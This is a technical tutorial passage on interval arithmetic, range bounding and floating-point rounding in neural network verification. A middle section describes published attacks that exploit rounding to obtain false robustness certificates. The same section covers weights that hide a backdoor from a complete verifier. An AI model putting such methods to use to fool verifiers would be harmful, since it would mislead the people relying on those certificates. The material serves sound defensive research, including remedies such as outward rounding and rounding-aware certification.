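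The *centred form* is similar but uses slopes measured from m instead of derivatives. We write f(x) = f(m) + (x − m) · h(x) and bound h over X. Here h(x) is 1/2 − x, which varies only half as much as the derivative. Alefeld (1990), in *Enclosure Methods*, works out this form for the same function and gives general formulas for any interval around 1/2. The table also shows the effect of halving the input interval.

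| Method | Result on [0.4, 0.6] | Excess width | Result on [0.45, 0.55] | Excess width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact range | [0.24, 0.25] | 0 | [0.2475, 0.25] | 0 |
| Expression evaluation | [0.16, 0.36] | 0.19 | [0.2025, 0.3025] | 0.0975 |
| Mean value form | [0.23, 0.27] | 0.03 | [0.245, 0.255] | 0.0075 |
| Centred form | [0.24, 0.26] | 0.01 | [0.2475, 0.2525] | 0.0025 |

Halving the input cuts the excess width of expression evaluation by about half, and that of the other two forms by three quarters.

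With m at the midpoint, only the largest absolute slope affects the result, so the mean value form is a Lipschitz bound with the constant recomputed for each box. Other centres also use the sign of the slope. On [0.1, 0.2], the derivative lies in [0.6, 0.8], so centring at 0.1 gives [0.09, 0.17] and centring at 0.2 gives [0.08, 0.16]. Both bounds are sound, so their intersection is too, and in this case it is the exact range, [0.09, 0.16].

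On wide boxes, the mean value form can give wider bounds than evaluating the expression directly. For f(x) = x · (1 − x) on [0, 2], the derivative lies in [−3, 1], so the mean value form gives [−3, 3], while direct evaluation gives [−2, 2]. Computing both bounds and intersecting them is safest.

This requires a sound interval rule for the new operation's derivative, or for each partial derivative if the operation has several inputs. The operation can have a kink if the rule covers the slopes on both sides. For ReLU, max(0, x), the rule returns [0, 1] on any interval around 0.

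### How fast the excess width shrinks

The pattern in the table holds generally. Let w be the longest side of a box X inside some fixed starting box.

Expression evaluation converges linearly, meaning the endpoints it computes are at most γ · w from the endpoints of the range, for a constant γ that doesn't depend on X.

The centred form and the mean value form converge quadratically, which means that the distance between the computed interval and the true range is at most κ · w², where w is the width of the input interval X and κ is a constant that doesn't depend on X.

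Moore proved the linear result in his 1966 book and conjectured the quadratic one for the centred form. Eldon Hansen then proved the quadratic result, as Alefeld recounts.

Both theorems have conditions. The linear one fails where an operation has unbounded slope, as √x does at 0. For √x − √x on [0, 0.0001], expression evaluation returns [−0.01, 0.01], which is 200 times as wide as the input, and the ratio grows as the input interval shrinks towards 0. For the mean value form, *On the evaluation of rational functions in interval arithmetic* (1981) gives the condition that the interval for the derivative is at most β · w wide, for some constant β.

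With one input, we can see why this is enough. Suppose F′(X) = [p, q] and the centre is the midpoint. Then the computed interval has width max(|p|, |q|) · w. There are two cases.

- If p is positive, f rises by at least p · w across the box. The computed width is q · w, so the excess is at most (q − p) · w. A function that falls works the same way.
- If [p, q] contains 0, neither |p| nor |q| exceeds q − p, so the whole computed interval is at most (q − p) · w wide.

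Either way, the excess width is at most the width of the derivative interval times the width of the input, which is at most β · w². A program can compute this product and report how loose its bound might be. Neumaier proves a version for many inputs.

The condition fails when the same Lipschitz constant is used for every box, and for ReLU on intervals around its kink. On [−r, r], the mean value form of ReLU gives [−r, r] although the range is [0, r], so the excess width shrinks only in proportion to r.

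Quadratically convergent bounds can also stay too wide relative to the range near a maximum or minimum, because the range itself shrinks quadratically there. For x(1 − x) on any interval centred on 1/2, the mean value form is four times as wide as the range, however narrow the interval.

The excess width shrinks faster, with w³, if a program finds the exact range of a function's quadratic part and bounds the rest with intervals. But according to Neumaier, finding the exact range of a quadratic in n variables can require solving up to 3ⁿ systems of linear equations.

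### Cutting the box into pieces

Narrower boxes have tighter bounds, so we can cut a box into pieces, bound each piece and take the hull of the results. If we cut [0.4, 0.6] into ten equal parts, expression evaluation of x(1 − x) gives [0.232, 0.26], and its excess width falls from 0.19 to 0.018. The mean value form gives [0.2399, 0.2503], and its excess width falls from 0.03 to 0.0004.

Cutting each side of an n-dimensional box into k parts produces kⁿ pieces. Reducing the excess width by a factor of 100 takes roughly 100 parts per side with a linear method and 10 with a quadratic one, or about 100ⁿ and 10ⁿ pieces in total.

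| Inputs | Linear method | Quadratic method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 6 | 10¹² | 1,000,000 |
| 784 (a small image) | 10¹⁵⁶⁸ | 10⁷⁸⁴ |

*Branch and bound* splits only the pieces that could still determine the final bound. If only a few pieces at each level need splitting, the number of evaluations grows like n · log₂ k instead of kⁿ, according to *Polytope Based Computation Of Polynomial Ranges* (2012), though on some problems the method has to explore far more pieces.

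The number of pieces that remain depends on the order of convergence. Suppose f rises like d² with the distance d from its minimum, and we already know the minimum value, so we can discard any piece whose lower bound exceeds it. If the lower bounds on pieces of width w are too low by up to C · w², the remaining pieces lie within about √C · w of the minimum. This distance is a fixed number of piece widths, so the number of remaining pieces stays roughly constant as w shrinks, although it is exponential in the number of inputs. If the bounds are too low by up to C · w, pieces remain out to a distance of about √(C · w), or √(C/w) piece widths, so their number grows as w shrinks. Neumaier calls this the *cluster effect* and credits the analysis to Baker Kearfott and Kaisheng Du.

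### Affine arithmetic

Subdivision treats the dependency problem by making every interval narrow. Another approach is to store how each quantity depends on the inputs. *Affine arithmetic*, which Neumaier credits to Luiz de Figueiredo and Jorge Stolfi, represents a quantity as

x₀ + x₁ε₁ + x₂ε₂ + … + xₙεₙ,

where the xᵢ are known numbers and each εᵢ is an unknown in [−1, 1]. Two quantities that share a symbol εᵢ are correlated. To recover an interval, we take x₀ plus or minus the sum of the other coefficients' absolute values.

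An input in [0.4, 0.6] becomes x = 0.5 + 0.1ε₁. Then x − x is exactly 0, and 1 − x is 0.5 − 0.1ε₁. Multiplying the two, we get

x(1 − x) = 0.25 + 0.05ε₁ − 0.05ε₁ − 0.01ε₁² = 0.25 − 0.01ε₁².

The linear terms cancel, which no interval rule could achieve. The squared term doesn't fit the format, so we bound it using a new symbol, ε₂. The standard multiplication rule uses only the fact that the term's absolute value is at most 0.01, and returns 0.25 + 0.01ε₂, or [0.24, 0.26]. A more careful rule also uses the fact that ε₁² is never negative, and returns 0.245 + 0.005ε₂, or [0.24, 0.25], which is the exact range.

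In exact arithmetic, linear operations add no new noise symbols, so rotations cause no wrapping. If the square starts as x = ε₁ and y = ε₂, eight rotations by 45 degrees return x and y to exactly ε₁ and ε₂.

For a new operation f, affine arithmetic needs a linear approximation and a proved error bound: numbers α, β and δ such that

|f(x) − (αx + β)| ≤ δ for every x in the input interval.

The result is αx + β + δε, where ε is a new symbol. For ReLU on [−1, 2], a good slope is α = 2/3. The difference between max(0, x) and 2x/3 lies between 0 and 2/3 on this interval, so β = 1/3 and δ = 1/3.

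Affine forms take more storage than intervals because nearly every nonlinear operation adds a noise symbol. Converting them back to intervals can also give wider bounds than interval arithmetic would. With x = 0.5 + 1.5ε₁, the affine ReLU result covers [−2/3, 2], while the ordinary interval rule gives [0, 2], so the interval rule is still worth keeping.

### Linear bounds

Neural network verification methods often bound a function with two linear functions, one below it and one above. CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) are well-known examples.

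For ReLU on [−1, 2], the upper bound is the straight line through the curve's two endpoints, (−1, 0) and (2, 2):

max(0, x) ≤ (2/3) · (x + 1).

This holds because the curve bends upwards, so it stays below any line that joins two of its points. For the lower bound, any line αx with α between 0 and 1 works, since αx is at most x when x is positive and at most 0 when x is negative. The area between the curve and this line is α/2 + 2(1 − α), which is smallest at α = 1. We therefore use

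x ≤ max(0, x) ≤ (2/3) · (x + 1).

On an interval [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the upper line has slope u/(u − l). CROWN and DeepPoly set the lower slope to 1 if u is larger than |l| and to 0 if it is smaller, which minimizes the area between the two lines. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, ReLU is already linear on the interval and needs no approximation.

To bound a network's output, the method starts at the output and works backwards. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, describe the procedure for a lower bound:

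1. Write the output as a linear function of the last layer's values.
2. Replace each value with a linear function of the previous layer's values. Use its lower line if its coefficient is positive and its upper line if its coefficient is negative.
3. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain.
4. Minimise the resulting linear function over the input box, by setting each input to its lower end if its coefficient is positive and to its upper end otherwise.

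We can apply this to the toy network with A = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and B = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), for x₁ in [0.7, 0.9] and x₂ in [0.1, 0.3]. The interval run showed that A − B is at least 0.2. Since x₁ − x₂ is always positive, A equals x₁ − x₂. The other sum lies in [−0.2, 0.2], so its upper line has slope 1/2 and

B ≤ 0.5 · (x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.1.

B has a negative coefficient in A − B, so we substitute this upper line:

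A − B ≥ 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 0.4.

Over the box, the right side has a minimum of 0.3, at x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.3. This proves a lead of at least 0.3, which plain intervals could not. The true minimum lead is 0.4, and the remaining gap comes from the line above B.

A new operation has to supply a lower and an upper linear function for every input interval it might receive, with a proof that they hold throughout that interval. With two inputs, the bounds are planes. For a product xy, expanding (x − l₁)(y − l₂) ≥ 0 gives the lower plane

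xy ≥ l₂x + l₁y − l₁l₂,

where l₁ and l₂ are the lower ends of the two intervals. For x(1 − x) on [0.4, 0.6], it gives 0.4x + 0.4(1 − x) − 0.16 = 0.24, the exact minimum. The corresponding upper plane gives only 0.28.

The lines for each operation depend on its input interval, so the method must first bound all the intermediate values. It usually does this by treating each layer in turn as if it were the output. Branch and bound can then split these intermediate intervals instead of the inputs. Shi and colleagues compute in advance where to split each kind of operation to minimize the area between the new lines. On one network with sine activations, their method raised the share of verified cases from 4% to 60%.

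Szász and Bánhelyi (2024), in *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, measured how much such methods tighten the bounds. On six networks with input intervals 0.02 wide, plain interval arithmetic gave output intervals 210 wide on average. The best method, which stored each neuron as a linear function of the inputs and added a new variable for each undecided ReLU, gave an average width of 0.41. On the largest network, with four layers of 1,024 neurons, it reduced the width from 1,089 to 1.2 but increased the time on a graphics processor from about 0.9 to 4.6 milliseconds.

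Their affine version gave bounds about seven times wider than the best method's on that network. In theory, the two ReLU rules allow exactly the same values, so the difference probably lies in the implementation. A version with separate lower and upper functions did much worse, with a width of 124. It used the constant 0 as the lower bound for every undecided ReLU, which discards the lower bound's dependence on the inputs.

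### Taylor models

A *Taylor model* replaces the linear function with a polynomial P of some chosen degree d, plus an interval that contains the error. If s is the distance from the centre of the box, then

f(m + s) lies in P(s) + R for every s in the box.

To add two Taylor models, we add their polynomials and their error intervals. To multiply them, we multiply the polynomials and keep the terms up to degree d. The new error interval bounds the higher-degree terms and the products that involve the old errors. For x(1 − x), the degree-2 model around 0.5 is 0.25 − s², where s = x − 0.5, with no error.

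We still have to bound the polynomial. Neumaier stresses that a Taylor model only reduces the original problem to this one. If we evaluate the polynomial with ordinary interval arithmetic, convergence is again only quadratic.

A higher degree helps most when large terms cancel. Neumaier's example of a function where it does not is

f(x) = 1/(1 − x) − 1/(2 − x).

Evaluating the expression on [−0.1, 0.1] gives an interval about 0.252 wide, and a centred form gives one 0.175 wide. The exact range is 0.152 wide, so no Taylor model could improve much on the centred form.

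The amount of computation also grows quickly. Each intermediate quantity has its own polynomial, and a polynomial of degree d in n variables has up to (n + d)!/(n! · d!) coefficients. This is 3,003 for 10 variables and degree 5, and 308,505 for the 784 pixels of a small image, even at degree 2.

Taylor models do best on long computations with few variables. One success was a verified calculation of an asteroid's path over ten years. In a comparison Neumaier reports, a Taylor model program added about a thousandth as much excess width per orbit as an established interval program, but took about 60 times as long. The error intervals in Taylor models still wrap, so Neumaier rejects the claim that these models practically eliminate wrapping. The asteroid calculation also relied on a separate technique to control the wrapping.

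### Automatic bounds on the remainder

To use a new operation in a Taylor model, we need its derivatives at the centre x₀ and an interval for the remainder. We can get the second by finding an interval I such that I · (x − x₀)ᵏ contains the remainder for every x in the box. Classically, we bound the k-th derivative over the box and divide by k!. *Universal Majorization-Minimization Algorithms* (2023) notes that the resulting interval can be very loose.

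The exponential function on [0, 1], with x₀ = 1/2 and k = 2, shows why. Its second derivative lies in [1, e], so the classical interval is about [0.5, 1.36]. To find the tightest one, we solve for the coefficient at each x:

(eˣ − √e − √e · (x − 1/2)) / (x − 1/2)².

This ratio is half of a weighted average of the second derivative between 1/2 and x. Since the second derivative increases, so does the ratio, and its extremes, about 0.703 and 0.981, are at the ends of the box. The tightest interval is therefore about a third as wide as the classical one. Each of the resulting quadratic bounds touches the curve at x₀ and at one end of the box. According to *Sharp Taylor Polynomial Enclosures* (2023), the tightest quadratic bounds typically touch the function at two or more points.

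In *Automatically Bounding the Taylor Remainder Series* (2022), Streeter and Dillon present AutoBound, an algorithm built on such intervals. It starts from the tightest bounds for functions of one variable, such as the exponential, and combines them through additions, multiplications and compositions. Anyone adding a function of one variable therefore has to supply a proved remainder interval for every centre and box, and AutoBound handles the formulas that contain the function.

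One of its examples is (3/2) · e³ˣ − 25x² on [0, 1], again centred at 1/2. Bounding the second derivative over the box gives I ≈ [−18.3, 110.6]. Using the tightest interval for the exponential term and subtracting 25 for the square term, which needs no approximation, gives I ≈ [−5.6, 28.3].

### Why no general method is both fast and tight

A. A. Gaganov proved in 1981 that computing the exact range of a polynomial over a box is *NP-hard*. An algorithm that always did this in time polynomial in the length of the input could be turned into a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists (P ≠ NP).

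Traylor and Kreinovich (1995), in *A bright side of NP-hardness of interval computations*, explain a version of the proof that translates a logical puzzle into a polynomial. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "v₁ or not v₂". Each variable vᵢ becomes a number xᵢ in [0, 1], with 0 for true and 1 for false. "Not vᵢ" becomes 1 − xᵢ, each "or" becomes multiplication, and the polynomial is the sum of the translated clauses.

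Each clause becomes a product of nonnegative factors, so the sum of these products is zero only if every product has a zero factor, which means that every clause contains a true statement. The puzzle therefore has a solution exactly when the polynomial's minimum on the box is 0, so anyone who could compute the range quickly could also solve the puzzle quickly.

For example, these four clauses exclude every possible choice for v₁ and v₂:

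(v₁ or v₂), (v₁ or not v₂), (not v₁ or v₂), (not v₁ or not v₂)

The polynomial is

x₁x₂ + x₁(1 − x₂) + (1 − x₁)x₂ + (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂),

which always equals 1. Expression evaluation returns [0, 4] and so can't rule out a solution.

Approximate bounds are also hard to compute. Kreinovich and Kosheleva, in *Approximate Version of Interval Computation Is Still NP-Hard*, prove that, for any fixed k > 1, it is NP-hard to find an interval at most k times as wide as the range. They start from polynomials whose maximum is either some number S or slightly less, depending on whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Raising the polynomial to a high power turns this small difference into a factor larger than k, so an interval at most k times too wide would be enough to determine whether the split exists. Kreinovich and Shary (2025), in *Estimating the range of a polynomial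 on an interval with relative accuracy*, use relative accuracy ε instead of a ratio of widths and find that the problem is NP-hard for every ε up to 1 and feasible above 1.

Even for narrow boxes of width ε, estimating the range to within ε² is NP-hard, although any slightly weaker accuracy ε^(2−δ) is feasible (Kreinovich, 2003, *Range estimation is NP-hard for ε² accuracy and feasible for ε^(2−δ)*). The quadratic convergence of the mean value form is therefore close to the best a fast general method can achieve.

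Michalak and Kreinovich prove in *Equivalent forms, different enclosures* that, unless P = NP, every feasible method for computing bounds gives different results for some equivalent formulas.

These results concern the worst case as the number of variables grows. Methods can still be fast and exact on special classes, such as formulas that use each variable once, and branch and bound is often much faster than its worst case. But unless P = NP, a method that accepts every polynomial must sometimes be slow or return loose bounds, and the same is true of methods that bound the outputs of neural networks.

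## Rounding errors and bounds that stay valid on a computer

All the bounds so far assume exact arithmetic. A computer rounds almost every result, so a program can apply a correct interval rule and still return an interval that leaves out the true value.

A floating-point number is an integer with a limited number of binary digits, multiplied by a power of two. Single precision (float32) keeps 24 significant binary digits, and double precision (float64) keeps 53. The gaps between neighbouring floating-point numbers widen as the numbers grow in magnitude. For example, float32 numbers between 2²⁴ (16,777,216) and 2²⁵ are 2 apart. When an exact result falls between two floating-point numbers, the computer normally returns the nearer one or, in a tie, the one whose last binary digit is 0.

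Suppose an interval program adds 2²⁴ and 1 in float32. The exact sum, 16,777,217, is halfway between two float32 numbers. Ordinary rounding gives 16,777,216 for both the lower and the upper bound, so the computed interval does not contain the exact sum.

### Outward rounding

*Outward rounding* means rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The sum above then becomes [16,777,216, 16,777,218]. The rounded interval always contains the exact one, so the rule is still an interval extension and the fundamental theorem still applies. Processors that follow the IEEE 754 floating-point standard support this with *directed rounding*, which always rounds in one chosen direction.

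Outward rounding doesn't correct errors in stored constants such as 0.1, so a program has to first replace each one with an interval that contains it. Float32 stores 0.1 as about 0.1000000015. If a program uses this number as both ends of an interval and multiplies by 8, both ends become about 0.8000000119. The multiplication is exact here because 8 is a power of two, so directed rounding doesn't widen the interval, and the interval misses the true answer, 0.8. The program can avoid this error by starting with the interval between the float32 numbers on either side of 0.1, which are about 0.0999999940 and 0.1000000015.

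The weights of a trained network don't need this treatment, because the float32 numbers in the file are the exact weights. A perturbation limit of 0.1 does need it, because binary floating point can't represent 0.1 exactly.

### What a new operation has to supply

Directed rounding keeps the bounds valid for a single addition or multiplication. A program can also round to nearest and then move each bound one floating-point number outward, since the exact result never lies beyond the next number. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) uses this second method in float64 to re-check its neural network certificates. It moves the results of exp, tanh and the square root four numbers outward. IEEE 754 requires a correctly rounded square root, but the library routine on the paper's test platform did not return one.

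Long sums have a shortcut. If a program adds up n products xᵢyᵢ, the total rounding error is at most

γₙ · (|x₁y₁| + … + |xₙyₙ|), where γₙ = nu/(1 − nu),

plus a tiny term for products very close to zero. Here u is 2⁻²⁴ in float32 and 2⁻⁵³ in float64, and nu must be below 1. For 784 products, γₙ is about 0.00005 in float32 and 10⁻¹³ in float64. The bound holds for any order of addition, so it suits fast matrix routines that choose their own order. It depends on the sizes of the products and not on their sum, so it is loose when large terms cancel.

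Functions such as exp are harder to round. A *correctly rounded* function returns the floating-point number nearest to the exact value, or the next one in the chosen direction if the program uses directed rounding. IEEE 754 recommends this for exp but doesn't require it. exp(x) can lie extremely close to the halfway point between two floating-point numbers, and then the library needs many extra digits to decide which way to round. An interval program doesn't need correct rounding, as long as it has a proved limit on the library's error and widens the result by that much.

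Math libraries differ in the accuracy they guarantee. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) compares two for the C language. MUSL guarantees correct rounding for the single-precision square root, but its documentation says only that other functions "should have small ulp error", which is not a proved bound. (An ulp is the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers.) CORE-MATH provides correctly rounded functions with formally verified algorithms, but its sine and cosine use 128-bit arithmetic, which most software verification tools can't handle.

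A library built for rounding to nearest can also return wrong results when an interval program calls it with directed rounding switched on. *RLibm-MultiRound* (2025) addresses this with functions that are correctly rounded in whatever mode the application has set. If no library covers a function, a program can enclose it using a polynomial and a proved bound on the remainder, as long as it evaluates the polynomial with outward rounding.

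### Ball arithmetic

*Ball arithmetic* stores a midpoint m and a radius r instead of two endpoints. To add two balls, a program adds the midpoints with ordinary rounding, adds the radii, and enlarges the new radius to cover the rounding error in the midpoint. It rounds the radius up. For multiplication, the radius is

|m₁| · r₂ + |m₂| · r₁ + r₁ · r₂ + rounding error.

For a new function f, the Lipschitz bound f(m) ± L · r is already a ball, so the program only has to increase the radius L · r by a proved bound on the error in computing f(m).

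The radius needs only a few digits even if the midpoint has thousands, so high-precision balls take little more computation than ordinary high-precision numbers. Arb, now part of the number theory library FLINT, works this way and includes exp and erf. INTLAB uses midpoints and radii for matrix products so that it can call fast ordinary matrix routines. But balls give looser bounds on products of wide intervals. As balls, [1, 3] · [1, 3] is (2 ± 1) · (2 ± 1) = 4 ± 5, or [−1, 9], while the endpoint rule gives [1, 9].

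### Rounding on graphics processors

Most neural networks run on graphics processors, through libraries such as PyTorch. Tsao and Talbot point out in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that PyTorch gives the programmer no control over the rounding direction. The verifier PyRAT rounds outward on ordinary processors, but it cannot do so on graphics processors, so its bounds there are not guaranteed to be valid.

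Tsao and Talbot ran several verifiers on nine problems with a limit of five minutes each. PyRAT's sound version solved only one, which they attributed to the time spent constantly switching rounding modes. Its GPU version answered three and got two wrong, reporting that a network was safe when a counterexample existed. The leading verifier α,β-CROWN made the same two mistakes on a CPU, but only because Tsao and Talbot had switched off its separate search for counterexamples. It had made no errors on this benchmark in its competition configuration.

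Rounding is a plausible cause of these errors, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. PyRAT's sound version ran out of time on both problems that the graphics version got wrong, so we can't tell what outward rounding would have changed.

NVIDIA's chips can round individual operations in either direction, so the hardware is not the obstacle. Tsao and Talbot's solver, JET, uses interval arithmetic with directed rounding on a graphics processor. It turns each layer into equations and adds the condition that the property fails. It then narrows the intervals, working forwards from the inputs and backwards from the outputs. If a box of intervals becomes empty, it contains no counterexample. Otherwise, JET tests the midpoint and splits the box. JET made no mistakes on the nine problems, but it proved no network safe. It found two counterexamples and ran out of time on the other seven problems.

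*TAO* (2025) works within PyTorch and computes a rounding-error bound for each operation separately. For functions such as exp, it relies on NVIDIA's stated maximum errors. It doesn't carry the bounds from one operation to the next because, according to the paper, this is impractical for deep networks. It therefore checks individual operations but doesn't bound the network's output.

### The network over real numbers and the program that runs

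A bound can be sound for the network as a mathematical function and still exclude what the deployed program returns. In float32,

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1.

The first sum loses the 1 to rounding. The formula equals 1 over the real numbers, so [1, 1] is a sound bound for it, but a program that adds in the first order returns 0. Here is what different interval methods return:

| Method | Result | Contains the real value, 1? | Contains the program's 0? |
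|---|---|---|---|
| Outward rounding in float64 | [1, 1] | yes | no |
| Outward rounding in float32, second order | [1, 1] | yes | no |
| Outward rounding in float32, first order | [0, 2] | yes | yes |
| Error bound for any order | about [−5, 7] | yes | yes |

Interval bounds contain both the real value and the value the program computes if the interval computation uses the program's number format, performs the same operations in the same order, and rounds outward. This works because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. If the verifier uses more precision than the program, it gives tighter bounds on the real-number network, but those bounds may not contain the value the program computes.

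A sharper rule can also give bounds that miss values the program computes. The SoftSign activation, x/(|x| + 1), increases over the real numbers, so evaluating it at an interval's endpoints gives its exact range. Manino and colleagues show that the float32 version doesn't always increase. It gives 0.9375 at x = 15, and about 0.93749994 at the slightly larger x = 15.00000286. On the interval between these inputs, the endpoint rule returns a lower bound of 0.9375, which is correct for the real function but higher than the program's output at the upper endpoint. Bounding the addition and the division separately in float32 gives a lower bound of about 0.9374997, which is valid for both the function and the program.

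The order of operations often isn't fixed. ONNX, a common file format for exchanging networks, doesn't have to specify it, so two machines can run the same file and return different numbers. Anyone who publishes a certificate should therefore state whether it covers the network in real arithmetic or the floating-point program. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* states that its certificates cover the network in real arithmetic, and a claim about the float32 program would have to treat rounding as an extra perturbation.

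### Attacks on verifiers that ignore rounding

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned these gaps into an attack. Their target was MIPVerify, a *complete* verifier, meaning that it is designed to settle every question with a proof or a counterexample. It relies on an optimisation program that itself works in floating point. The attack has three steps:

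1. Take an image that the verifier certifies and darken it until the certificate is about to fail.
2. Find the allowed variation of that image that comes closest to changing the label.
3. Change its pixels by random amounts of up to 0.0000002, without leaving the certified box, until the running network gives a different label.

Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 images from each of two datasets, with five implementations of the same network, and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. They succeeded most often, on 32 of 64 images, with the implementation that uses a faster but less accurate method for convolutions.

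CROWN, which uses looser, linear bounds, certified 29 of the 32 original handwritten digits but none of the darkened ones, so an attacker had no false certificates to exploit. But Jia and Rinard then built a network by hand for which CROWN gave a false proof. They also warn against verifying a slightly larger box than necessary to allow for rounding error, because an attacker who controls the weights can make that error larger too.

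Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues designed such weights in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021). Their network contains a neuron whose largest value is ω − ω + 1, where ω is above 2⁵³. The deployed program adds the 1 last and gets 1. The optimisation software used by the verifier, MIPVerify, can add the terms in another order and get 0, which hides part of the network's behaviour. The researchers tried 8,500 parameter settings with three optimisation programs, and MIPVerify missed the counterexample every time.

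A weight of 2⁵⁴ would look suspicious, so Zombori and colleagues spread it over up to 50 layers, where the weights average about 2. The attack still worked in nearly every case. It can also hide a *backdoor*, a change in behaviour triggered by a secret pattern such as one bright pixel in the corner of an image. Here the verifier is wrong even about the network computed in exact real arithmetic, and outward rounding inside the verifier would have prevented the false proof. They propose making tiny random changes to the weights, which stops this attack but doesn't guarantee protection against others.

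In 2025, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity designed a backdoor triggered by the machine running the network instead of by the input. According to Murray's *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), the backdoor opens when the network runs with a particular order of summation or arithmetic precision. For example, a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ can output 0 or 1 depending on the order and precision, and later layers can use that output to change the label. A correct proof about the real-number network doesn't rule this out, because the program computes a different function.

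### Are such failures rare in practice?

These attacks use images close to the point of failure or weights chosen to make the verifier give a wrong answer. With ordinary networks and images, rounding errors may be too small to change its answer.

Murray tested this on a certifier that does its own calculations in exact fractions, so that only the network's rounding could cause a false certificate. It certifies an image if the winning score leads by more than a Lipschitz constant times the size of the perturbation. On three normally trained float32 networks, Murray searched near every certified test image for an image with a different label. Murray found no failures at the standard perturbation sizes, 0.141 to 0.3. Failures did occur around specially constructed inputs, but only for perturbations between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002.

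Rounding also made little difference in two other tests. Manino and colleagues translated networks from a verification competition into C and re-ran the counterexamples that verifiers had found. For 206 of 208 unsafe properties, at least one counterexample still worked in float32. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, replacing some stored values with differently rounded ones changed none of 8,549 verdicts.

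But Murray then altered the digit classifier's weights, adding 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect in the next layer. Over the real numbers, the two changes almost cancel and the Lipschitz constants don't change. In float32, the large values cause large rounding errors. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000, but the search now refuted 24 of those certificates. For similarly altered networks, it refuted 204 certificates (2.5%) on clothing images and 370 (7.9%) on small colour photographs. These counts are lower bounds because the search can miss failures.

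So the reply seems right for normally trained float32 networks at the usual perturbation sizes, but wrong when someone untrusted supplies the weights. It is also weaker for complete verifiers, which certify up to the exact limit of robustness and leave no margin for rounding error. A clean benchmark record adds little support, since most benchmark problems have no known correct answer. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) points out that a false proof goes unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample.

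### Certifying the program itself

Murray's remedy is to subtract the rounding error explicitly. The new certifier approves an image only if

lead − L · ε − E > 0,

where the lead is the one the program computes, L is the Lipschitz constant of the real-number network, and ε is the perturbation size. E bounds the rounding error at the original image plus the largest rounding error at any image within ε of it. A larger L couldn't do this job, because rounding makes the program's output jump, and functions with jumps have no Lipschitz constant.

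The certifier finds E layer by layer. If the rounding error entering a layer is at most D, the error leaving it is at most αD + β, where α is roughly the largest factor by which the layer can multiply a difference in its input, and β is the rounding error the layer adds. The certifier must also prove that no value grows too large for the number format. Before deployment, it can tighten E by running the network in float64 and measuring how far the float32 values are from the float64 ones.

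Murray compared this with GPUPoly, which runs DeepPoly on graphics processors and adds a rounding allowance to every product. The table gives certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and the tool certifies. GPUPoly covered a smaller set of perturbations, so the useful comparison is between each tool's two columns.

| Images | Murray, real numbers | Murray, float32 | GPUPoly, real numbers | GPUPoly, float32 |
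|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 90.46% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 0.02% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 0.02% |

GPUPoly's rounding allowances multiply from layer to layer, while Murray's method makes one deduction at the end. The number format matters more than the method. If the network runs in float64, neither tool loses any certificates. In float16, which has 11 significant binary digits, Murray's certifier certified no inputs, and neither did GPUPoly, even with a more generous accounting of rounding. For a dot product with n = 3,072 terms, nu is 1.5 in float16, where u is the unit roundoff, so the bounds on rounding error are useless.

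General tools for verifying C programs model floating-point arithmetic exactly, so in principle they avoid the gap between real and floating-point arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tried eight of them on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the tools gave the correct answer for 11% and a wrong answer for 3%, and they could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Proof checkers are another option, and TorchLean includes a formal model of float32 arithmetic.

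### Quantised networks

A *quantised* network replaces floating-point numbers with small whole numbers, often of 8 bits or fewer, to save memory and time. Sums of whole numbers are exact in any order unless they grow too large for the format. Jia and Rinard therefore suggest quantisation to make the verified network and the running program agree exactly.

*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) bounds the difference between the quantised network and the original over a whole box of inputs. The method runs both networks on *zonotopes*, the sets of points that affine arithmetic describes, and subtracts the results.

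The quantised network needs a rule for a new operation. After each layer it rounds a value x to the nearest whole number and then clamps it, replacing anything below 0 by 0 and anything above a maximum C by C. Separate rules for rounding and clamping would each add a noise symbol, so Debbas and colleagues treat the two steps as one operation. For C = 3 and x in [−1, 5], their rule gives

(2/3)x + 1/2 ± 5/6.

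At x = 2.4, for example, the operation returns 2, and the rule gives bounds of about 1.27 and 2.93. The ordinary interval rule returns [0, 3] for every x in this range. Debbas and colleagues distinguish six cases by which ends of the input interval reach the clamps, and prove that the band is sound and as narrow as possible in each. The proof assumes exact arithmetic. A program can't store the slope 2/3 exactly, so it has to widen the band slightly.

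A refined version also records that the output can't leave [0, 3]. Debbas and colleagues tested it on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, against the symbolic method of an existing tool, QEBVerif. On the two smallest input regions, the refined version gave error bounds that were 70 to 85% narrower on average and took 65 to 80% less time. On larger regions, QEBVerif's bounds were tighter. The plain zonotope version was nearly 300 times faster than QEBVerif's method on average and gave competitive bounds.

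## Interval rules for the operations in neural networks

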